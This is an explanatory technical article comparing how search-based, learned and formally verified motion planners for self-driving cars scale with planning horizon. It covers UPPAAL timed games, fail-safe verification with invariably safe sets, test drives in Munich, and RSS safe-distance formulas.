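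Other developers have also saved passes. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a better numerical method to get the same accuracy from three passes as from five. In *FlashDrive*, which speeds up NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, the middle passes changed the result so evenly that the planner could reuse an earlier calculation for four of its eight passes. This cut trajectory generation time from 114 to 48 ms.

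### How a policy looks ahead without a plan

A policy that outputs only the next action needs one network call per decision, whatever the intended planning horizon. The policy in *DriveMind* (2025) takes 3.87 ms. It doesn't simulate the future while driving, so any foresight it has must come from training.

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and receives a reward or penalty after each step. Training adjusts the network to increase the expected value of

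r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + γ³·r(3) + …,

where r(k) is the reward after k steps and γ is again the discount factor. When the simulated car hits a queue, the penalty makes the actions that led up to the crash less likely in future. The effect is weaker for earlier actions, because each step in between multiplies the penalty by γ. After enough crashes, the network brakes when a queue appears in its input, without working out what would happen otherwise.

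The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. DriveRL, a driving policy that the carmaker Xiaomi describes in *DriveZero* (2026), was trained at five steps per second with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Its effective horizon is therefore 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or 20 s, which is slightly longer than a gentle stop from 130 km/h takes.

Penalties count for gradually less the further away they are, with no sharp cutoff at the effective horizon. With these settings, a penalty 5 s away counts for 78% of an immediate one, a penalty 20 s away for 37% and a penalty a minute away for 5%. A discount factor of 0.9 would shorten the effective horizon to 2 s, and a crash 5 s away would count for only 7%. The effective horizon also depends on the length of the time step. At ten steps per second, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 10 s, and 0.995 gives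 20 s.

An effective horizon of 20 s means that training rewarded the policy for outcomes over roughly that time. The policy may still miss a danger 20 s away if the hazard is absent from its input or was too rare in training. Developers would also have to retrain the policy to extend its horizon, whereas they could extend a search-based planner's horizon by giving it a faster computer.

### Training time and running time

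"Scales linearly with the horizon" can describe a method's training time or its running time, and one can grow while the other stays the same. *Autoregressive long-horizon prediction of plasma edge dynamics* (2025), a study from outside driving, trained networks to predict the behaviour of a plasma step by step. Training on sequences of up to 50 steps took ten times as long as training on single steps, on the same type of processor. Once trained, the networks all took exactly the same time to run, and those trained on longer sequences made better long-range predictions.

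Training DriveRL took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, or some 2,000 processor-hours. The developers do this once for each version of the policy, and every car that uses it benefits. A search-based planner starts again in each planning cycle, apart from tables it can compute in advance. Within one-shot planning, *MISTY* similarly moves the repeated refinement of a diffusion planner into training, so that a single pass is enough on the road.

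A longer horizon affects imitation learning and reinforcement learning differently. A network that imitates recorded driving can learn from a driver who braked for a queue 6 s before reaching it. Because the driver has already looked ahead, a longer horizon mainly requires longer recordings. In reinforcement learning, the simulator has to run longer episodes, and more actions come before each crash, which makes it harder to identify which of them caused it.

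Moving the computation into training doesn't remove the worst case either, because the exponential lower bound of Kearns and colleagues applies to any method that learns only from a simulator, including a neural network in training. Driving is easier than the worst case because the simulator can penalise the network as soon as the gap to the car ahead becomes too small, before any collision.

A network of fixed size can also store only a limited amount from training, and it has to handle every scene with the same parameters, whereas a search-based planner works on the particular scene in front of the car. A learned planner is fast because it gives an approximate answer, and its running time does not indicate how good the approximation is in a scene unlike those in its training data.

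### Learned planners that take seconds

Some learned planners are slower than many searches, usually because they generate text before they plan. In *FactorDrive*, Huang, She and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to reason about the scene in two to five written steps, then output a driving decision and eight future positions. On an NVIDIA H100, a processor built for data centres, the model took an average of 3.46 s per decision over 400 scenes. The median was 3.42 s, so a few slow cases did not inflate the average.

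The trajectory covers 4 s. If the car waited for the answer while moving at 50 km/h, it would travel 48 m and have only about half a second of the plan left. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, the reasoning lowered the average collision rate of the predicted trajectories only slightly, from 0.12% to 0.10%, before a further round of training.

A language model runs once for every token it writes, so its running time grows with the length of the text rather than with the planning horizon. In Alpamayo 1.5, writing about 16 tokens of reasoning takes 272 ms, more than twice as long as generating the trajectory. *FlashDrive* reduces this to 58 ms by using a small network to draft several tokens at once for the main model to check. *ColaVLA* (2025) reasons in the network's internal representation instead of in text. It takes 727 ms, compared with about 3.7 s for two other language-model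 planners on the same processor, but this is still seven times the usual limit.

Developers can also call the slow model less often. *DriveMind* calls a vision-language model about once every 100 steps. Each call takes almost 3 s, which adds only 30 ms per step on average, but a car that needs the answer immediately still has to wait almost 3 s.

A longer horizon can even help such a system. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) lets the car act on a stored forecast while a language model works on the next decision. With a 1 s forecast, the decision arrived about 3 s after the forecast ran out. The forecast became long enough to cover the delay somewhere between 2 and 4 s, and at 12 s it left almost 8 s to spare. No collisions occurred at any of the five horizons tested, but the average speed fell from 73 km/h with the shortest forecast to 50 km/h with the longest, because the car drove more cautiously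 as its information aged.

### Fitting the computation to the deadline

Even a network that always performs the same calculation can finish late if other programs are using the processor. Before each planning step, *SlackDrive* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) chooses how much computation to do so that the plan is likely to arrive on time. The method was tested on a network that predicts future scenes along with the car's trajectory. The network has several settings, which differ in how many image tokens, or pieces of visual information, it processes, but not in the length of the plan.

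SlackDrive first measures the normal running time and average driving score of each setting. On the road, it divides the actual time of every completed run by the normal time for that setting. From the recent ratios, it keeps a running average μ and a measure of their variation σ. Before the next step, it picks the setting with the best score among those that satisfy

normal time × (μ + κσ) ≤ deadline,

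where κ sets the safety margin. If none does, it picks the fastest. Suppose the deadline is 250 ms and the two available settings normally take 84 and 226 ms. If the factor in brackets is 1.1, the slower setting should take at most 249 ms, and SlackDrive uses it. If the factor rises to 1.5, the estimate becomes 339 ms, so SlackDrive switches to the faster setting, which should need 126 ms.

Pei and colleagues also tested three fixed settings on 10,439 recorded scenes. The score ranges from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

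| Image tokens | Normal running time | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 | 54 ms | 62.9 |
| 432 | 84 ms | 81.2 |
| All | 226 ms | 88.5 |

The scores for the full network and the 84 ms setting differed by less than one point in 53% of the scenes. But in 352 scenes only the plan from the 84 ms setting caused a collision, while in 26 only the full network's plan did. When the smallest setting was compared with the full network, these counts were 1,414 and 29. The network planned just as far ahead at the smaller settings, but with less information about the scene, whereas a search-based planner that runs short of time may have to stop at a shorter horizon.

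Adapting the setting helped moderately when the load on the processor varied. With a deadline of 180 ms and a score of zero for late plans, the full network scored 0, the fixed 84 ms setting scored 81.1 and SlackDrive scored 83.3. With a 250 ms deadline, SlackDrive's lead over the best fixed alternative grew to 4.8 points. But with deadlines below 130 ms, even the smallest setting was often too slow under load, so SlackDrive did not reliably meet the usual 100 ms limit. It also did worse than a fixed setting when delays spiked unpredictably, because recent running times did not help predict the next spike.

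## What happened when both were timed on the same driving problem?

In *CommonUppRoad*, Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) timed exhaustive search and reinforcement learning on the same model of a traffic scene. As they raised the time limit of the problem in equal steps, search time grew exponentially and learning time grew linearly. Both results come from a single scene and show how long a laptop took to prepare a strategy in advance, not the time a car needs to plan on the road. In one case from the group's earlier experiments with quarry vehicles, learning scaled much worse than search.

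### A traffic scene as a game

The framework converts scenes from CommonRoad, an open-source toolset with almost 4,000 scenarios from real traffic, into models for the model checker UPPAAL. Each model is a *timed game*, a two-player game with clocks that measure the time since certain events. One player, the planner, chooses an action for the car at fixed intervals, such as a turn or a change of acceleration. The other player, the surroundings, controls everything else, such as when another driver pulls out. A *strategy* gives the permitted actions in each state, and the planner wins if its strategy keeps the car safe whatever the surroundings do.

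For example, a car may have 4 s to clear a 20 m junction. Each second, it can drive fast and cover 6 to 8 m, or drive slowly and cover 3 to 5 m, with the exact distance depending on its surroundings. At the start, the strategy permits both actions, because even a slow second of only 3 m leaves 17 m, and three fast seconds cover at least 18 m. If the slow second covers only 3 m, the car has to drive fast in the next second. If it covers 5 m, another slow second is still safe.

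The road, the parked vehicles and the destination are constants in the model, so they do not multiply the number of states. The program detects collisions by covering each vehicle with circles and checking the distances between the circles' centres.

### Turning infinitely many moments into finitely many zones

Clocks take real values, so another driver could pull out at infinitely many different times, such as 3.1 s or 3.14 s. UPPAAL groups these values into *zones*, sets of clock values described by inequalities such as 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 or x − y ≤ 2. Because the rules of the game compare clocks only with whole numbers, if a driver may pull out at any time between 3 and 5 s, the model checker can process all of these moments together. The number of zones stays finite because differences between clock values no longer matter above the largest number in any rule.

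The search covers every reachable combination of a zone with the other variables. It rules out each action after which the surroundings could force a collision or push the car off the road. If a state has no permitted actions left, the search also rules out the actions that lead to that state, and it repeats this step until there are no more actions to rule out. The remaining actions form the *permissive* strategy, which contains every safe choice. The search is sound and complete because it is exhaustive.

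Zones solve the problem for time but not for steering and acceleration. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, a follow-up published three months later, Gu (2024) explains that no algorithm can decide reachability for every model that mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. UPPAAL therefore leaves the continuous variables out of its symbolic search and uses values sampled at fixed intervals. The first version of the framework also had only two turning speeds. The search is complete only in the sense that it finds a safe strategy if one exists using these few actions at these fixed times.

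### Learning within a safe strategy, or checking afterwards

A permissive strategy keeps the car safe but may never get it to its destination. A car that needs to turn left may wait until the time limit, or drive straight on and turn back later. To find a fast route, Gu and colleagues let a reinforcement-learning algorithm choose among the permitted actions. Over many simulated drives, called *episodes*, the algorithm scores each combination of state and action and learns a preferred action for each part of the state space. The permissive strategy serves as a shield, so the learned route is as safe as that strategy. The route may still miss the destination, for instance if there were too few episodes.

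The other option is to learn a strategy without a shield and then use UPPAAL to check that the car never collides or leaves the road, and that it always reaches its destination, whatever the other vehicles do. If either check fails, the user increases the number of episodes and starts again.

Checking a finished strategy takes less computation than finding all the safe ones, because the car's own choices are already fixed. In the earlier example with five actions and one other driver, a check has to follow only three of the 15 branches at each time step. Over eight steps, that leaves 6,561 sequences instead of 2.6 billion. The number still grows exponentially with the horizon, but with a base of 3 instead of 15. A failed check rules out only the strategy that was checked. The learning algorithm may have missed a safe one, so this method is not complete.

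### Ten scenes with nearby destinations

In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues converted ten CommonRoad scenes and ran them on a MacBook Pro with an M2 chip and 16 GB of memory. They set the time limit to ten time units and placed each car close enough to its destination to arrive within that limit. UPPAAL found a safe strategy and a route within it for all ten scenes.

| Scene | Search for all safe actions | Learning a route within them |
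| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.9 s | 24.6 s |
| 2 | 2.3 s | 5.1 s |
| 3 | 0.32 s | 1.3 s |
| 4 | 3.5 s | 8.1 s |
| 5 | 0.14 s | 13.8 s |
| 6 | 14.4 s | 21.8 s |
| 7 | 12.0 s | 12.7 s |
| 8 | 0.055 s | 6.5 s |
| 9 | 0.054 s | 6.4 s |
| 10 | 0.15 s | 15.4 s |

The search was faster than learning in nine of the ten scenes, and about 100 times faster in four of them. The exception was the first scene, where two moving vehicles were close to the car. In the other scenes, those vehicles were far away by the time the car approached its destination.

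The two columns measure different tasks, so they don't show that search is the better way to find a route. The search produced the set of safe actions, and the learning algorithm then had to find a way to the destination using only those actions. A safe route requires both steps, which together took between 1.7 s in the third scene and 53.6 s in the first. Checking whether the model contains any collision-free drive was faster, at 4 ms to 3.2 s, but such a drive may depend on the other vehicles happening to cooperate.

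### A longer time limit

In the second experiment, Gu and colleagues used the second scene and increased the time limit and the distance to the destination together. The time to find all safe actions grew exponentially, while the time to learn a route using only those actions grew linearly. Learning cannot begin until the search has finished, so the total time still grew exponentially.

UPPAAL explores each state only once, however many sequences of actions lead to it, so the growth did not have to be exponential. Since it was, few sequences in this scene can have led to the same state within the time limits tested. On a finite road and with finite precision, new states would eventually run out and the growth would slow, though perhaps only at sizes that no computer could handle.

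Learning without a shield took less time than the search, but the published curve covers only the final round of learning, whose result passed both checks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the total can exceed the search time when the failed rounds are included. The time added by the failed rounds depends on how the user increases the number of episodes. If each round has twice as many as the previous one, all the failed rounds together take less time than the final round. If the user adds the same number each time and succeeds on the tenth attempt, the total time is 5.5 times that of the final round. The checks add further time in both cases.

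Roughly linear growth in learning time is expected for a fixed number of episodes, because an episode that lasts twice as long takes about twice as long to simulate. It matters more whether the algorithm also needs more episodes at longer horizons, and one scene isn't enough to tell.

Neither curve measures how quickly a car could react. The framework can convert a finished strategy into a decision tree, which selects an action through simple comparisons, so the long computation takes place before the drive. If a car had to repeat that computation for every new traffic situation, even the fastest scene would take about 17 times the usual 100 ms. The linear curve measures training time for only one scene.

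To reduce the search time, Gu and colleagues suggest dividing a long route into sections and planning each separately. In the earlier five-action example, two searches of eight steps would take 0.8 s in total, instead of the 42 hours needed for one search of 16 steps. But each section has to end in a state from which the next section has a safe plan, and they leave how to ensure this to future work. CommonRoad's *External Projects* page lists the converter, so other groups can repeat the experiment, although none seems to have published a replication.

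### The effect of a better reward

In the follow-up, Gu timed one more scene, in which a car enters a junction, turns left and drives to its destination. Gu varied both the shield and the reward function. The plain reward function was a weighted sum of terms for safety, progress and comfort, with a bonus for reaching the destination. Such weights can favour the wrong behaviour. For example, if an obstacle permanently blocks the only route, the penalties for waiting may add up to more than the penalty for a crash, so crashing scores best.

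A *reward automaton* switches between reward rules depending on the situation. While the car drives normally, its rewards for safety, progress and comfort all grow steadily. When it comes too close to an obstacle, the safety reward falls and the other two stop growing, so progress can't make up for the danger. UPPAAL can check such rules before learning starts.

| Method | Search | Learning | Episodes | Total |
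| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shield and reward automaton | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 | 49.9 s |
| Shield and plain function | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 | 50.8 s |
| Reward automaton only | none | 15.1 s | 20 | 15.1 s |
| Plain function only | none | 310.8 s | 500 | 310.8 s |

Computing a shield before learning cut the total time to about a sixth with the plain function. With the reward automaton, it more than tripled the total time, but the result was safe by construction. These times exclude the checks Gu ran afterwards to verify the strategies learned without a shield. The comparison also somewhat favors the plain function, because Gu chose its weights after studying the reward automaton.

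Nearly all of the difference in learning time comes from the number of episodes. One episode took between 0.6 and 0.8 s in every row, but learning with the plain function alone needed 25 times as many episodes. The horizon was the same throughout, so poor guidance can add far more learning time than a longer episode would.

### More vehicles and longer missions

The group had compared search and learning before, on a problem from Volvo's construction equipment business. Autonomous trucks in a quarry carry stones from a pile to one crusher and then to another, and the planner decides which truck does each task and when. Unlike a planner for a car in traffic, this one controls all the vehicles, but it can't control how long each task takes.

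In *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents* (2020), Gu, Enoiu and colleagues compared exhaustive methods with learning for two to six vehicles. As the number of vehicles increased, the time for the exhaustive methods grew exponentially, while the learning time grew in a way they describe as "nearly linear". With four vehicles, an exhaustive search took more than 5 hours and learning took about 3 minutes. With five, the search ran out of memory. With three, however, the search was the fastest method, partly because it assumed that every task takes a fixed time.

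*Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents* (2022) repeated the comparison with improved versions of both methods, and the search now accounted for uncertain task times. The experiments varied the numbers of tasks and vehicles. The learning times below are for the faster of two implementations.

| Vehicles | Tasks | Search | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 s | 0.57 s |
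| 4 | 3 | 18.1 s | 2.2 s |
| 5 | 3 | 53.8 min | 38.2 s |
| 6 | 3 | out of memory | 7.9 min |
| 2 | 5 | 0.06 s | 0.35 s |
| 2 | 8 | 1 s | 3.4 min |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9 s | 33.7 min |

Learning scaled better than search with additional vehicles, but its computation time no longer grew almost linearly. Going from three to six vehicles multiplied the learning time by more than 800. Search scaled better with additional tasks. Going from five to ten tasks multiplied the search time by 64 and the learning time by almost 6,000. At ten tasks, fewer than one in ten learning attempts produced a strategy that covered every case.

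More tasks mean a longer sequence of decisions, so this result is more relevant to planning horizon than the result for the number of vehicles. It conflicts with the curves for the car. The learning algorithm used only the simulated runs in which the vehicles completed all their tasks, and random decisions rarely complete a long list of tasks, so most of the computation produced nothing it could learn from. This is close to the worst case described by Kearns and colleagues, in which there is a single hidden reward. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that learning may do worse than search when a car has few actions to choose from and a long way to go.

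A later version of the quarry planner also learned from unsuccessful runs. Gu, Jensen, Seceleanu and colleagues (2022) combined it with an automatic loop that learns a strategy, checks it exhaustively and, if the check fails, learns again from more runs. They proved that any strategy the loop returns is correct in the model, but the loop may never return one. In their experiments, the loop found a strategy that passed the check for 41 of 50 problems. Some of the others failed even after 100,000 runs.

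Uncertain timing made the problems much harder. One problem with three vehicles and variable task times took 100,000 runs and almost 5 hours, while another with four vehicles and more crushers but fixed task times took 5,000 runs and less than half an hour. Variable times let the vehicles' actions overlap in many different orders, and the strategy has to work for all of them.

In one of the failed cases, the learned strategies reached the goal with a probability above 97% within a few hundred runs, but none passed the exhaustive check even after 100,000 runs. Once failures are rare, they seldom occur in random simulation, so additional runs bring little improvement. These strategies would have scored well on a test of average success, but a strategy fails the exhaustive check if even one sequence of events leads to failure.

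### A safe strategy with coarse sensors

A strategy can also pass the exhaustive check and still bring the car closer to other vehicles than its designers intended. UPPAAL's symbolic search cannot handle floating-point numbers, so Gu's follow-up stores them as integers; with four decimal places, 2.12 becomes 21,200. The software also updates the positions of the car and the obstacles only when it reads the sensors, and uses the old values in between.

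Gu deliberately reduced the numerical precision to one digit after the decimal point and the sensor readings to one every two time units. UPPAAL still produced a safe strategy. Gu then simulated the car under this strategy 100 times in each of three settings and recorded its distance to an obstacle. The car sometimes came closer than the unsafe-distance threshold in the two coarser settings, but never in the finest one.

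The unsafe distance was three times the distance that counted as a collision, and Gu does not report any collisions. The results do not contradict the proof, because the search had ruled out only collisions. But the close approaches disappeared at the finest setting, which suggests that rounding and slow sensing caused them. Larger errors of the same kind could cause collisions.

If the software checks for collisions only every half second, it can miss a collision between two cars crossing at a junction. At 50 km/h, a car moves 7 m between checks, more than the length of most cars. Cutting off a heading in radians after one decimal place can also cause an error of almost 0.1 radians, which moves the car's calculated position sideways by up to 2 m over 20 m of travel.

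Gu proposes checking for such errors before any search or learning begins. UPPAAL can simulate the physical motion alongside the stored values and estimate the probability that they differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If they do, the user has to increase the precision or read the sensors more often, either of which can slow the search.

Another remedy is to make the game harsher than reality. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) does this for shields in the driving simulator Carla by overestimating the car's acceleration and underestimating its braking power. These shields also allow for a delay between an observation and the action that follows it, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the delay. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a later tool for UPPAAL, divides a continuous state space into finitely many cells and uses simulation to approximate where each action leads.

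The proof holds only up to the time limit, even with better sensors and larger margins. In the experiment with ten scenes, the model returned to its starting state after ten time units, so later collisions did not count. The search could therefore accept a strategy that left the car at full speed just short of a stationary queue.

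## Can a short plan be proved safe for all time?

A short plan can be proved safe beyond its planning horizon if it ends in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The simplest such state is standing still in a place where stopping is allowed. The planner can therefore avoid a long search, as long as each short plan ends in a verified fallback manoeuvre and the planner keeps that fallback available until it has the next one. The proof rests on assumptions about other road users, the sensors and the brakes, and most objections to it concern these assumptions.

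### States in which a crash is already certain

The car that approached a motorway queue with a 2 s horizon ended its plan in an inevitable collision state, a concept that *Inevitable collision states* introduced. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of his planning textbook, LaValle gives the example of a vehicle at 100 km/h two metres from a large wall. The region of such states is hardly larger than the wall at walking pace, but becomes much larger as speed increases.

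*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) uses a robot on a straight line to derive three conditions for safe planning. First, the planner must consider the robot's own dynamics, such as its braking distance. Second, it must consider how other objects will move. If an object approaches at speed w, a robot with speed v and maximum acceleration a must stop and then reverse until it is moving away just as fast, which requires a distance of (v + w)²/2a. With both speeds at 50 km/h and a at 7 m/s², this is 55 m, four times the distance needed just to stop. Third, the planner must reason over an infinite time horizon, because in general a collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future. Among stationary obstacles, a horizon equal to the stopping time is enough.

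Fraichard then examined museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair that had moved through crowds without noticeable collisions. All of them violated at least one of the conditions. Fraichard offered the deliberately provocative conjecture that the people around them had avoided them. A car can also have a clean record in traffic because other road users avoid it.

### States from which the car can stay safe

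Finding every inevitable collision state takes too long for a car in traffic, and most programs for this use only one predicted motion per road user. Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, instead look for states that are certain to be safe. An *invariably safe set* contains the states from which the car can avoid collisions at all later times, whatever other road users do within the motion assumptions.

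Safe states are defined recursively, so a state is safe if the car can get from it to another safe state without a collision. The first set contains the states in which the car is standing still behind a stopped vehicle, in a part of the lane where it is allowed to stand. The second contains all states from which the car can reach the first set within a short interval without a collision. Each further set is built in the same way from the previous one, going backwards in time.

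Some states outside the invariably safe set lead to a crash only if the driver ahead brakes hard. Since the driver may never do so, a state outside the set isn't necessarily an inevitable collision state.

The exact set also takes a lot of computation, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller one based on two distances to the vehicle ahead. At the *safe distance*, the car can stop in time even if the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop. At the *evasive distance*, it can move completely into a free neighbouring lane in time. A state is invariably safe if the car keeps either distance. The smaller set leaves out some safe states, such as those in which the car must brake and steer at the same time, but it contains no unsafe ones.

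Swerving becomes more useful as speed rises. Suppose the reaction time is 0.3 s, the car can brake or swerve at 8 m/s², and it has to move 3.5 m sideways to avoid a stationary obstacle. At 50 km/h, it needs 16 m to stop and 17 m to swerve. At 130 km/h, it needs 92 m to stop but only 45 m to swerve.

Pek and Althoff compared two plans for overtaking a car in a town. Both lasted 3.5 s and avoided every position that the other vehicles could occupy in that time. One ended at 10.3 m/s and the other at 11.1 m/s, 2.7 m further along. Only the slower plan ended in the invariably safe set. After the faster one, the car was too close to the next vehicle to be sure of stopping behind it. An ordinary collision check would have passed both plans. Checking whether a plan ended in the safe set took less than 0.3 ms. The computation time for this check grows linearly with the number of road users, whereas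 each extra reacting vehicle multiplies the size of a full table of states.

### The proof by induction

Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, built a checking system around these sets. The car's ordinary planner, which can be of any kind, proposes a plan based on what other road users will most likely do. The checker finds the *time-to-react*, the last moment on this plan at which the car is still in the invariably safe set, and plans a fallback manoeuvre from there. The fallback must avoid every position that other road users could legally reach and must itself end in the invariably safe set. The car may drive only the verified combination of the plan's first part and the fallback.

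The proof that this keeps the car safe works as follows:

1. The car starts at a standstill, and remaining there is its first verified fallback.
2. While the car follows a verified plan, the system looks for a new plan with its own fallback.
3. If it finds one in time, the car adopts it.
4. If it doesn't, the car continues with the old plan, including the old fallback.

Whether the search succeeds or fails, the car enters the next cycle with a verified plan. By induction it always has one, although each calculation covers only a few seconds. Suppose the car has a verified plan to hold its speed for 2 s and then brake. If the driver ahead brakes after 1 s, the car can still follow this plan safely, because the calculation already allowed for such braking.

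A late plan therefore reduces progress or comfort, but not safety. This helps search-based planners in particular, because their computing time can vary widely from scene to scene. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses fallback trajectories to halt the car if the planner can't compute an optimal trajectory within a critical time. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff also store the latest fallback in redundant memory so that the car can carry it out if the planning computer fails.

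The designer has to decide how hard the fallback may brake. According to *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the car is more likely to need its fallback if that fallback is more comfortable. Gentle braking takes longer and covers more road, so other road users have more opportunities to get in the way and fewer new plans pass the check.

### Everywhere the others could be

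To verify a fallback, the system needs to know every place that other road users could reach. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated such a check in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. In the version that Pek and colleagues describe, the system does the following for each road user:

1. It starts with all positions and speeds that are consistent with the sensor readings, including measurement errors.
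2. It computes every state that the road user could reach during the next short interval with any acceleration up to a limit. This is the *reachable set*.
3. It converts these states into the area of road that the road user could cover, given its length and width.
4. It removes the areas that only illegal behaviour could reach, such as those that require reversing or changing into an oncoming lane.
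5. It repeats the calculation for the next interval, up to the end of the verification horizon.

The system then computes the area its own car could cover, including errors in following the plan. If this area never overlaps with anyone else's during the same interval, the plan is free of collisions. Because each area is computed for a whole interval, two vehicles can't pass through each other unnoticed between checks, as they could with the coarse sensor readings in Gu's UPPAAL experiment.

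If a fixed number of variables describes each road user, every time interval takes about the same amount of computation, so computation time grows roughly linearly with the horizon. It also grows only linearly with the number of road users, because the system predicts each one separately. A reachable set covers all sequences of actions at once without recording which one leads where, whereas a search tree has a branch for each sequence.

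The drawback is that the sets become very large. Take a car that is travelling at 100 km/h, can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² and never exceeds 130 km/h. Not counting its own length, its possible positions along the road cover the following distances:

| Time ahead | Length of road it could be on |
| --- | --- |
| 1 s | 5 m |
| 2 s | 20 m |
| 4 s | 66 m |
| 6 s | 133 m |
| 8 s | 205 m |

The car may also have changed lanes by then, so the same stretch of the neighbouring lane can be blocked too. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe regions can eventually fill the whole drivable area. A longer verification horizon can therefore mean that fewer plans can be proved safe, even when the computer has plenty of time.

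Their solution uses two horizons. The long plan relies on the most likely behaviour of other road users, and the system verifies only the first part of that plan and the fallback. By the time the car reaches the later parts, new measurements have narrowed down where the other road users are. In one of their simulated motorway scenes, a car two lanes away might cut in, and the fallback was to swerve onto the hard shoulder. Prediction took 11 ms, planning the fallback 4 ms and checking it 1 ms, for a horizon of 4 s. In a town scene with a pedestrian crossing on a red light, the three steps took 14 ms in total for a horizon of 5 s.

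### Searching for the last safe moment

The longer a car can safely follow its plan, the less often it needs a new fallback. In *Determining the Maximum Time Horizon for Vehicles to Safely Follow a Trajectory*, Magdici, Ye and Althoff (2017) use binary search to find the maximum safe time.

The program first computes an upper bound on how long the car can wait before starting an emergency manoeuvre. This is the time at which the plan first enters an area where another vehicle could be. The lower bound is the latest moment the car could start braking fully along its planned path and still stop before that area. Steering may allow the car to wait longer, so the true limit lies between the two. The program tries to plan an emergency manoeuvre from the middle of this range, then searches the later half if it succeeds and the earlier half if it fails.

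Binary search works here because if the car can escape at some point in the plan, it can also escape from any earlier point by following the plan until then. With 16 candidate moments, the program needs about four or five attempts instead of up to 16. If the optimiser fails to find an escape manoeuvre that exists, the resulting horizon is shorter but still safe.

Magdici and colleagues tested the method in simulation with traffic recorded on the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles. In one set of scenes, the car started at 16 m/s, 18 m behind a slower vehicle. It could safely follow its first plan for 2 s and the next for 1.4 s. The method planned seven emergency manoeuvres, compared with the 95 required if it had planned one at every 0.1 s time step. With three surrounding vehicles, it planned eight instead of 56. However, each search involves several attempts, so computing time may fall by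 less than the number of manoeuvres. The safe time also became shorter as the car approached other vehicles, so the most critical situations required the most computation.

### Test drives in Munich

Pek and Althoff installed their 2021 system in a BMW 7 Series and ran 127 driving experiments at speeds of up to 54 km/h. To plan a fallback quickly, the system first checks whether braking alone is enough and otherwise plans a swerve. It treats motion along the road and across it as two separate problems. Both are *convex*, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

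The first of three published examples used a deliberately bad planner, which chose random speeds and wove from side to side. It accelerated the test car, a BMW, to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle. The fallback took over after 7 s and stopped the car directly in front of the dummy. In the second example, a simulated car cut in and then braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. In the third, the BMW swerved around a foam pedestrian. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 ms respectively, and the car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. The scenes were simple, and the obstacles were either foam or simulated.

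To find out how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route into Munich. They then applied the check to the driver's steering and acceleration at each moment. In the drive with the most interventions, the system ran 6,157 checks and found no new fallback in 101 of them, or 1.64%. They examined each case by hand:

| Reason | Cases | Intervention justified? |
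| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that the system isn't overly conservative. The evidence is limited because the system never controlled the car on these drives. If it had braked in one of the 101 cases, later situations would have been different, and the driver behind might have reacted. The 1.64% also corresponds to about 23 s of a 23-minute drive, and passengers could notice the interventions if that time were split into many short episodes.

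### A formula for the following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which uses formulas for safe distances instead of computing sets. A following distance is safe if the rear car can't hit the front car even when the front car brakes as hard as possible. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has to make a *proper response*, which in this case means braking. The minimum safe distance is

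d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During this time, it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max.

The formula describes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only at b_min. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Comparing where the cars stop is enough, because after their speeds become equal, the front car is slower and the gap shrinks until both are at rest.

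Suppose both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

18.06 + 0.25 + 137.72 − 81.50 = 74.53 m,

or about 2.1 s of driving. If the rear car can also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 23 m. The choice of braking limits thus matters far more than the response time, which accounts for only 18 m of driving at constant speed. The calculation involves no search and takes the same time whatever the planning horizon.

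*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two cars approaching each other in one lane. In the second case, both cars are responsible for braking, and the safe distance allows for the possibility that both accelerate during their response times.

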